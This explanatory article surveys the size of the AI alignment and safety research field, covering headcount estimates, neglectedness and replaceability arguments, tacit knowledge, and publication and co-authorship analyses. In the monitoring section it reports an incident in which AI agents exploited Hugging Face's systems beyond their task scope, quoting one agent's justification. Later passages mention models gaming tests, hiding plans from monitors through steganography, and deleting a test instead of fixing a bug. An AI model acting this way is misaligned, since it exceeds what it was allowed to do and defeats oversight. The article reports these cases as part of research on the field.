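# How few people do AI alignment research, and what would be lost if they left

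## What alignment research is, and what it means for a field to depend on few people

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the underlying worry in 1960, when he told builders of machines to make sure the purpose they put in was the one they really wanted. The subject gained momentum in the early 2000s, and it has become a practical concern now that companies release AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Few people do this research, and many of them work for a small number of companies, institutes and non-profits. A few dozen departures, or one funder's decision to stop supporting the work, could matter far more here than in a large field such as cancer research. The effect would depend on what these people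 do and whether anybody else could do it.

### What alignment researchers do

*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes AI models, describes the alignment problem as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Researchers work on this problem mainly through training, interpretability, evaluation and monitoring.

Training work shapes the model while developers build it. The standard method is learning from human feedback. As *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes it, developers collect possible outputs, ask people which of two is better, and train the model to follow those preferences. For example, when a customer asks a chatbot for a refund that the shop does not owe her, one draft might politely refuse and another might falsely promise the money. An annotator picks the refusal, and after many thousands of such choices the model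 produces fewer false promises. But annotators' choices are only a proxy for what people want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, recounts an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which output quality, judged by a better measure, first rose and then fell as the model was optimised harder against such a proxy.

Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained model. For each word it produces, a language model computes how much weight to give each earlier part of the text, and researchers can read these weights as an "attention map". Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026, cited in Großmann) use internal signals of this kind to detect misbehaviour that the output alone might not reveal.

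Evaluators test a model, usually before release. In the simplest case, they send it a few hundred harmful requests and count the refusals. A good score may partly reflect that the model has learned what a test looks like. Großmann reports that when Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts describing evaluation procedures, the models refused more often on safety tests.

Monitoring covers AI systems in use. In 2026 agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests and investigates frontier models, examined the incident. One agent had written "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A monitor is a program or a person that looks for lines like this one. Some monitors check each action before the agent carries it out, which slows the agent down.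 Others review the record afterwards, when the damage may already be done. Penalising a model during training whenever its written reasoning looks bad can produce a model whose reasoning looks fine but whose conduct has not improved.

All four kinds of work belong to AI safety, a wider field that also includes governance, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities and the prevention of misuse. The difference matters because a model that does exactly what its user intends can still help that user poison someone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes alignment among its priorities, along with the screening of commercial DNA orders, filters against child abuse images and faster repair of software in critical infrastructure. A count of "AI safety researchers" may include people who work on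 any of these.

Alignment research is harder to separate from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common conception, in which a system is aligned when it reliably executes the tasks that users give it. Under that definition, making a system better at tasks is alignment work, and nearly everyone at an AI company would count as an alignment researcher. A stricter definition separates what a system can do from what it does when a shortcut is available. For example, whether a coding model can fix a bug is a question of capability, while whether it fixes the bug when it could simply delete the test that exposes it is a question of alignment. Learning from human feedback serves both purposes, so no count of alignment researchers can be fully precise.

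### Where they work, and what outsiders cannot reach

The contributors to the Singapore document come from all four kinds of organization that do this research. Some work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at non-profits such as Palisade Research and the Center for AI Safety, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its Japanese and Korean counterparts, or universities such as Berkeley, Oxford and Tsinghua.

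These places can't substitute for one another, because their staff have different access to AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer does. With white-box access, a researcher can examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its architecture and its activations (the values it computes while running). Access to related material, such as training data, source code, logs and versions of the model without the usual refusals, is separate from both. At the start of 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of the training, and developers decided what they did receive.

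The labs have a security reason for this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that someone who can see activations and gradients (which measure how changing each weight would change the output) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and possibly the weights themselves. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site, but either way outsiders need the developer's permission.

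Researchers outside the labs can study open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Singapore document puts these between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. A university group can therefore do serious interpretability work on somewhat older systems. It cannot study an unreleased model or alter a frontier model's training run, and it seldom has the computing power to do a comparable run itself. An academic who suspects that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes can test this on a small model, but only a lab's staff can test it at full scale before the product ships.

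### Neglectedness, and the objection from tractability

The usual argument that a small field deserves more people comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. Its members compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to the problem; its size counts separately, under scale. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turns this into an equation in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

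good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

Because the middle terms cancel, a quantity nobody can estimate directly can be split into three that people can at least debate. The last factor depends on the size of the field. One more person in a field of 100 raises its effort by 1%, while one more in a field of 10,000 raises it by 0.01%. If the two problems match in scale and tractability, the newcomer to the small field does a hundred times as much good.

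This assumes diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each additional researcher achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. Progress is then k × ln(N) for N researchers, where k is a constant, and the next researcher adds roughly k/N. As a first estimate, losing half the researchers reduces progress by k × ln 2 whatever the size of the field, but that takes 50 resignations in a field of 100 and 5,000 in a field of 10,000.

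That estimate probably understates the loss, for two reasons. First, it treats departures as the reverse of arrivals, so it assumes that only the least useful work is lost, but the person who leaves may be the one with the best ideas. Second, 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase at very small scales. If an experiment takes five people, a team that shrinks from five to four may lose the whole experiment.

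Proponents of the argument from neglectedness acknowledge a weakness in it, which is that a field may be small because little can be done in it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. It accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, but only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent it by addressing its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. Neglectedness is a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people who would benefit.

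Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks alignment has no general solution. Human intentions conflict and change, so there is no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, results in computer science limit what anyone can prove about whether a system meets it. For sufficiently general systems, whether a system meets a given alignment property on every possible input is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle it in all cases. For ordinary feed-forward neural networks, the question is NP-hard, which in practice means that the computation needed for a guaranteed answer can grow explosively with the size of the network.

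Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, and they count more against certifying a system as safe than against making it fail less often. The same theory rules out a general procedure for verifying ordinary software, yet software companies still employ testers. He also grants that narrow objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and he calls alignment an important form of risk control. So the objection is strongest against those who think only a full solution will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, comes close to that position. If partial solutions are worth almost nothing, an extra researcher is valuable only if the field eventually finds a full one. But if each improvement prevents some accidents, the extra researcher is useful right away. This second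 view seems closer to the truth for the systems now in use, but whether it holds for much more capable ones is an open question.

Tractability is also the hardest of the three factors to score, since it concerns work that nobody has done yet. How neglected a problem looks depends partly on how broadly it is defined, so "alignment" will seem more neglected than "AI safety" on the same facts. Claims that alignment is neglected can also overlook indirect work. Most progress on ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, and much of what makes AI models behave well may likewise come from engineers who would not call themselves alignment researchers.

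### Replaceability and tacit knowledge

Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would do if that person left. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the standard example in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). Sophie works for a charity and saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired the next candidate, who would have saved nine, so Sophie's own contribution is one life a week.

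MacAskill's example assumes a queue of good candidates, because charity jobs are highly competitive. 80,000 Hours, which had popularised the idea, retreated from its simpler versions in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) and apologised for having put people off useful jobs. If someone turns down a skilled post, the employer may find nobody else suitable and leave it empty, or may have to hire someone much less able. Whoever does take the post also leaves, or passes up, some other job. In a small field this can undo the replacement altogether, because a lab that fills a gap by hiring from a non-profit leaves a gap there.

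A successor with the same qualifications may also fall short because some know-how is tacit, meaning that people hold it but have not written it down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes a case in which physicists could measure the difference such knowledge made. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire crystals had a quality factor, a measure of how slowly their vibrations die away, of up to 400 million. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not get above about 50 million. In the summer of 1998, Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still failed. The Moscow physicist returned to Glasgow the following summer, and after another week of work they measured a value above 100 million, the first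 in the West.

The Glasgow group mostly learned patience from their visitor, who would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a result. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and used a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which halved the pumping time. Published reports rarely include details like these, and the Moscow physicists may not have realised that anyone needed to hear them.

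Machine learning has the same problem, though perhaps in a milder form, because researchers can share code exactly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Papers Don't Tell You* that authors routinely leave out implementation details. They built an AI system that fills in the gaps by studying the code of related papers, running its own attempts and correcting them. On 40 recent papers, its versions performed on average within about 10% of the originals. This is a reason to expect faster recovery than the sapphire physicists managed. But the method draws on related work whose code is public, and for much of what a frontier lab learns from its own training runs, no such work exists.

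### Three forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal can mean that researchers leave the field, move to another employer, or stay but lose money, access or freedom to work. The likely damage differs in each case.

When researchers leave the field, whether for retirement, another profession or capabilities research, their papers and code remain, but their unwritten knowledge goes with them unless they have already taught it to someone. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that passing on such knowledge requires the expert's direct involvement. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it. In alignment, some knowledge would probably be lost,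 and the remaining work would slow down while newcomers relearned it. The number of trained juniors when people leave probably matters more than the number who leave.

When researchers change employer, the field keeps their skill and its headcount stays the same, but the old employer loses what they knew and never wrote down. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organisations, teams typically never record the reasons for design decisions, the memory of past failures or the habits of the group. A researcher who leaves a lab for a university also loses access to unreleased models, though she may gain the freedom to publish what she thinks. A researcher who moves the other way gains access, but leaves one fewer independent critic outside the labs. Such moves mainly shift the ability to find problems, or to speak about them, from one place to another.

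Researchers who stay but lose the means to do their work keep their knowledge, at least at first. When a grant ends, the experiments it paid for stop. An evaluator whose access shrinks to black-box testing can still find faults in a model's answers but can no longer look for their causes. A team barred from publishing, or from pursuing a question, can stay employed while outsiders learn nothing from it. The expected harm is delay, and the sapphire case suggests how long that can last even when nobody quits. The Moscow group kept its skill throughout, but it was short of money and had weak ties to Western laboratories, and other groups went without the measurement for two decades. If the delay goes on, people without money or access eventually look for other work, and when they leave, the field loses their knowledge too.

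## The people: a 2025 count of safety researchers by organisation

The loss if AI safety researchers left would depend partly on how many there are and how many of them share an employer. There is no official register of these researchers. The most detailed public list is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which Stephen McAleese compiled alone and published on the discussion forum LessWrong. His main count covers technical AI safety, which includes evaluations, AI security and work against misuse as well as alignment. He counts policy, governance and advocacy separately, as non-technical safety.

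### How McAleese counted

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, to find organisations. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, shared further data with him. McAleese estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He calls each final figure "an intuitive guess".

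Large labs don't have a team page that lists everyone who works on safety, so he read their research agendas and papers and estimated how many people it would take to produce them. He included only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, so an engineer who spends one day a week on safety is not counted.

McAleese estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, 1,100 in total, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. His technical table adds up to 629 FTEs, but 25 of those belong to three organisations that have closed, so the shares below use the remaining 604. The total printed under the table, 645, is left over from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. McAleese replaced both entries with a single entry of 30 after a commenter asked about the duplicate.

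### Where they work

The ten largest entries in the technical table hold 287 FTEs, or 48% of the field.

| Organisation | Start | Main category | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Evaluations | 50 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Interpretability | 40 |
| METR | 2023 | Evaluations | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Miscellaneous | 30 |
| Apart Research | 2022 | Miscellaneous | 30 |
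| Goodfire | 2024 | Interpretability | 29 |
| MATS | 2021 | Miscellaneous | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | Miscellaneous | 20 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Evaluations | 19 |
| Constellation | 2021 | Miscellaneous | 18 |

The five largest organisations have 181 FTEs, or 30% of the total (28% of the outdated total of 645). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which all build frontier models, have 90 between them, or 15%. OpenAI has 15 of these and Meta has 5.

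Outside evaluation depends on even fewer employers. McAleese lists only three organisations under evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, with 100 FTEs between them. The UK institute accounts for 50 of these and has another 25 in his non-technical table. Those 75 jobs, about 7% of his total count, depend on one government's budget.

At the other end of the list, 38 of the 66 active entries have five FTEs or fewer, and some are single researchers. Together these 38 have 128 people, about a fifth of the field. A group of three may not survive one resignation, whereas the UK institute would disappear only if a government or a board acted.

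Three organisations in the table closed in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute has no successor in the table. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved out of research and now appears in the non-technical table, with 5 FTEs working on advocacy. The third was Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, and Bowman now leads a team at Anthropic.

The second of these shows how much one closure can matter in a narrow specialty. McAleese counts 18 FTEs in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, and 10 of them were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other 8 work in three groups, the largest of which has 5 people.

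Organisations that started in 2023 or later employ 243 of the 604 FTEs, or 40%. Their staff may have years of experience from elsewhere, but the organisations have had little time to train successors.

### How fast the field has grown

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his data, which gives growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and 24% a year in technical organisations. At 21%, the number of FTEs doubles in a little over three and a half years.

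McAleese had an estimate of each organisation's size only for 2025, so to calculate this rate he assumed that it had been that size ever since it started. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from 2010, its first year. On this basis, the table adds up to 56 FTEs in 2015 and 108 in 2016, because five groups dated 2016 are added at their 2025 size. One commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such work, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. If the early numbers are too high, real growth was faster than 21%.

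The rise from 300 to 600 since 2022 implies growth of about 26% a year, but McAleese did not compare the same list of organisations at two dates. His 2025 table includes groups that existed in 2022 but that he had not listed then. Counting only the entries that were active in 2022 gives 386 FTEs for that year, which would mean growth of about 16% a year since. But 386 is probably too high, because it uses 2025 staff numbers for organisations such as Anthropic. The real rate could be above or below 21%.

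There are also weak signs of a slowdown. Groups that started in 2023 have 136 FTEs, those from 2024 have 83, and those from 2025 have 24. When a commenter suggested that the curve was flattening, McAleese replied that it was only September 2025 and the data did not yet include all of the year's new organisations. New groups are also harder to find than old ones. If growth continued at 21%, the field would have about 730 technical FTEs in autumn 2026, but the trend is uncertain.

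The non-technical side seems to have grown faster, from 100 to 500 FTEs. McAleese gives a rate of about 30% a year, although he fitted a straight line, which doesn't grow at a constant percentage rate. His count of people using the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar also suggests growth, from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, but more people may have adopted the tag for work they were already doing.

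### What the count misses

Several readers, some with first-hand knowledge, told McAleese that his numbers were too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 in the table. Another commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table.

The figure of 40 for Anthropic also seems low given the company's structure. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists 13 safety teams there, including teams for interpretability, control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned) and stress-testing Anthropic's own alignment work. Forty people would make about three to a team. Some of the 13, such as Trust and Safety, fall outside McAleese's definition, but the remaining teams would still be small for a company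 that publishes as much as Anthropic does. McAleese conceded that he could be underestimating labs that had grown so quickly.

Universities are a larger gap. McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, as the researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out. The count probably misses a professor who works on making language models honest but has never called the work "AI safety", or someone who divides the week between safety and ordinary model evaluation. The same researcher noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical table lists one researcher at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang of Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

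Some entries are too high. McAleese counted 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but agreed to lower the figure after a member of the centre said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The technical total also includes people who run training programmes and may do little research themselves, such as some of the 20 at MATS.

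One commenter tried to estimate the error in the 2025 count from McAleese's past revisions. McAleese had always revised his estimates for past years upwards, because he kept discovering groups that had existed for some time. His 2022 estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, and his 2025 estimate for the same year was over 100. The commenter argued that if the pattern held, the true 2025 figure was 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

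Much of the revision for 2016 came from a change of method, which weakens this argument. In his earlier post McAleese had assumed that organisations start with one person and grow steadily, so switching methods raised the old figures even for groups he already knew about. Corrections from insiders are better evidence, and they imply an undercount of at least a third at Google DeepMind and of 80% at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. But people are more likely to write in when a number is wrong, so these two may not be typical. A total somewhat under 1,000 for technical safety in 2025 seems a reasonable guess, and 600 is better read as a minimum.

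The count changes far more with the definition of safety research. Arb Research estimates that over 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models using feedback on their output. Post-training teams at most labs do this work, which includes learning from human feedback. Adding them would nearly double McAleese's technical count.

### Safety staff compared with everyone else

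The labs declined to tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many of their employees work on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. She published the result in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four employed more than 11,000 people, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

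Glass.ai used a generous definition. It included people working on computer security or on keeping chatbots from worsening users' mental health, temporary fellows, participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". But a search of public profiles misses anyone who does not describe their job online.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none offered another. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its main teams, and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, since an engineer who trains models may spend much of her time making them safer, but outsiders can't check the claim without the company's own figure.

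Arb Research's estimates support the same conclusion. Among the same four labs and Meta, it estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at the lab with the highest share and under 1% at the lab with the lowest.

The Glass.ai figures make the field look more concentrated in the frontier labs. McAleese counts 85 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, and has no entry for xAI. If Glass.ai's 373 replaced those 85 and the rest of his table stayed the same, the frontier labs' share of the field would rise from 15% to about 42%. The 42% is probably too high because it combines a broad count of the labs with a narrow count of everyone else, and the 15% is probably too low. Under either figure, most of the field works outside the frontier labs.

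A low percentage of safety staff does not prove that a lab neglects safety. Olson herself notes that a core team of about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. A small team with enough computing power can solve a hard problem if it is well defined. But part of the job of safety staff is to check everything that thousands of colleagues produce, and it is less clear that a small team can do that.

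In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that there were perhaps 100,000 researchers improving machine learning and 300 working on alignment, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. He took the 300 from an estimate of all technical safety researchers, which he thought was generous. He extrapolated the 100,000 from the 30,000 people who attended one machine learning conference in 2021. At OpenAI he counted about 7 of some 400 employees on the team for scalable alignment, meaning methods that would still work on systems more capable than their human supervisors.

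Both sides of the ratio have grown since then. One commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was rising by 30 to 40% a year. If so, and if technical safety grew by 21%, the ratio would worsen by about 7 to 16% each year. The ratio is of limited use for judging what would be lost if safety researchers left, though, because most of the 100,000 do not work on the largest models, and many of them could move into safety research if paid to.

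### Agendas that rest on a handful of people

A count by organisation can hide how few people understand a particular line of work. Arb Research sorts the field by research agenda, a set of related questions and methods, and estimates the FTEs behind most of them. It uses a narrower definition of safety than McAleese's, closer to alignment, and leaves out misuse and policy. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and many of their ranges are wide, such as 5 to 50 FTEs for research on control.

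The ranges can't be added up to give the size of the field, because one researcher may work on several agendas. Even the lower ends sum to roughly 1,100, excluding iterative alignment. But the ranges show how unevenly people are spread. Reverse engineering, which tries to work out a model's exact computations, has 100 to 200 FTEs. Safeguards on deployed models, such as filters and monitors, have over 100, and so do tests of what models are capable of. Of the roughly 60 agendas with a figure, 18 have an upper estimate of ten FTEs or fewer.

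Most of the small agendas are theoretical. The learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to define mathematically what it would mean for a human and an AI to be aligned, has 3 FTEs, and Arb Research names Vanessa Kosoy first among them. Brain-like AGI safety has between 1 and 5 FTEs, and the only researcher named is Steven Byrnes. The aim is to work out how the human brain produces social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something similar into future AI. Heuristic explanations, with 1 to 10 FTEs, tries to predict rare and extreme behaviour in a model from its structure, without waiting for a test to produce it.

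Three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, so if one left, the agenda would lose a third of its effort, while the field as a whole, which McAleese counts at 604 people, would lose about 0.2%. If the person who devised the theory left, the other two might struggle to continue.

Several of these agendas face the tractability objection. Aschenbrenner doubted in 2023 that abstract work cut off from real machine learning systems would help. There is also a published critique of the learning-theoretic agenda, and there are several of natural abstractions, a similarly small programme on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. The field would lose little when these agendas ended if the critics are right, but if they are wrong, the mistake would be hard to notice because almost nobody would be left to show what the work could have achieved.

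Some small agendas address practical problems rather than speculative ones. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers work on tests of steganography, in which a model hides information in text that looks ordinary. A model that could conceal its plans this way would defeat any monitor that reads its written reasoning. Some researchers reply that written reasoning already leaves out much of what drives a model's behaviour, so hidden messages add little to the problem. Either way, whether today's monitors can be fooled like this matters to every company that relies on them.

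Large employers can also depend on individuals. In an 84-page document it calls a constitution, Anthropic tells its model Claude to respect people's rights and to avoid helping anyone harm others. According to Mint, one person was the document's main author. If that person left, Anthropic would still have the text but might lose the reasons for its wording.

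## The papers: how much of published AI research concerns safety

Losing a few hundred full-time safety researchers would matter less if thousands of other people published work on the same problems. Counting papers is one way to check. A count can include work by academics whom McAleese's headcount missed, but it leaves out work that companies don't publish. Most available counts use papers accepted at conferences, which matter more than journals in machine learning.

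### Growth at the leading conferences

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences, four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. They used a language model to sort the papers, by title and abstract, into four classes: ethics (harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy), safety (aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems), reliability (matters such as how well an image classifier copes with noise) and everything else. The model was instructed to keep doubtful cases, which produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. A second pass used a longer prompt to assess how central safety was to each candidate. Silva and Oduro kept the 2,182 papers in which safety was at least as important as the other goals.

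They found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The number grew 38-fold but the share only 13-fold, because the conferences nearly tripled in size. The share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences, also found the steepest growth in safety and robustness topics.

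Safety papers therefore roughly doubled every year, while McAleese's count of full-time safety researchers grew by about 20 to 25% a year. These researchers may each have published more, or sent more of their work to conferences, but that could hardly explain the whole gap. Much of the growth probably came from people outside the organisations on his list.

The 6.4% figure is less certain than it looks. Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from a different developer, repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers in the first pass, but they agreed less on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count (Cohen's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the two researchers reviewed these disagreements and sided with the first model in 29 of 34 cases, but this was not an independent check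 of the study or its definitions. The trend over time is more reliable than the 6.4% figure, because the looser first-pass count follows the same curve, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher.

Three areas make up 72% of the papers. Interpretability has 761, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and alignment training has 398. The four topics that safety researchers mention most when they argue for the importance of their field have 28 papers over six years, with 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests of dangerous capabilities, 2 on control and 1 on biological risk.

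This doesn't mean that almost nobody works on them. Even if only as many people work on control as Arb Research's lowest estimate, they would surely have produced more than two papers. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, so their figures don't cover the research that appears there.

Agent foundations stayed about the same size in Silva and Oduro's data, with 6 papers in 2020 and 7 or 8 in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva and Oduro write that the specialty "almost disappeared", but that is true only of its share.

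### What companies publish and what they leave to others

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment.

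Because many papers have authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

The six universities still wrote more safety papers in total, about 438 to the companies' 255, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any one of the universities. Much of the work that other researchers build on therefore came from three companies, although citations partly reflect fame, and a paper about a widely used product will attract them.

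The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics still gave attention to bias in models. They also searched all the generative AI papers for eight high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
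|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on users, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies but at least six times as many on medicine and misinformation, a gap that their larger output doesn't fully explain. On accuracy the two groups are nearly level, perhaps because customers notice when a chatbot invents facts. No paper in either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

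The method is crude, though. Strauss and colleagues counted a paper as medical if its title or abstract contained words such as "hospital" or "clinician", so they could have missed a paper about diagnosing patients that used none of these words. Only about a quarter of the medical papers they found concerned safety.

They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity). That can't be the whole explanation, since universities don't sell chatbots and still reached only 6%. They also say that companies keep records of how people use these systems to themselves, which may matter more. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier needs conversations that she can't get. If this is right, hiring more academics would not fill the gap without better access.

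The number of published papers can also fall when no researchers have left. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Public databases are also incomplete. OpenAlex, the large open index the study started from, contained no Anthropic papers, so the team had to collect them from the company's website.

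### What happens when the best-connected authors are deleted

AI safety and AI ethics researchers share some problems, such as explaining why a model gave the answer it did. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often the two groups write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, although the 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors.

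The researchers scored each paper by the proportion of its keywords that were on their safety list, and scored each author by adding up the scores of that author's papers. Then they drew a network in which each point is an author and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. They kept only the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, because including those with one would have made the network too sparse to analyse.

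In the full network, 83.1% of the links join two people from the same camp. If authors chose partners without regard to camp, the figure would be about half, judging by the number of links each camp has. Roytburg and Miller then removed the 100 authors with the most links and measured the share again. They repeated this with the top 200, 300 and 400.

| Authors deleted | Links within one camp |
|---|---|
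| 0 | 83.1% |
| 100 | 85.8% |
| 200 | 89.7% |
| 300 | 90.5% |
| 400 | 90.7% |

Removing the best-connected authors reduced the share of links that run between the two camps from 16.9% to 9.3%. Most of the change came from removing the first 200 people, about 4% of the network, and removing the last hundred made almost no difference. Removing authors at random should leave the share roughly unchanged, because links within and between the camps would disappear at the same rate. The drop therefore means that the best-connected authors hold disproportionately many of the links between the camps.

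Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be quite right. Two people who have each published only on their own side cannot have written a paper together, so the links between the two sides must involve authors who have worked on both. By the study's scoring, 51% of the authors in the network have used keywords from both lists, which makes the split look less sharp.

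The study claims that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between AI safety and ethics researchers, but the supporting table measures authors. Any two researchers in the network can be linked by a chain of co-authors, and the chain with the fewest steps is called the shortest path. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

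However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. So nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors and most short routes pass through them. The removal test is better evidence that the connection between the two camps depends on a few people.

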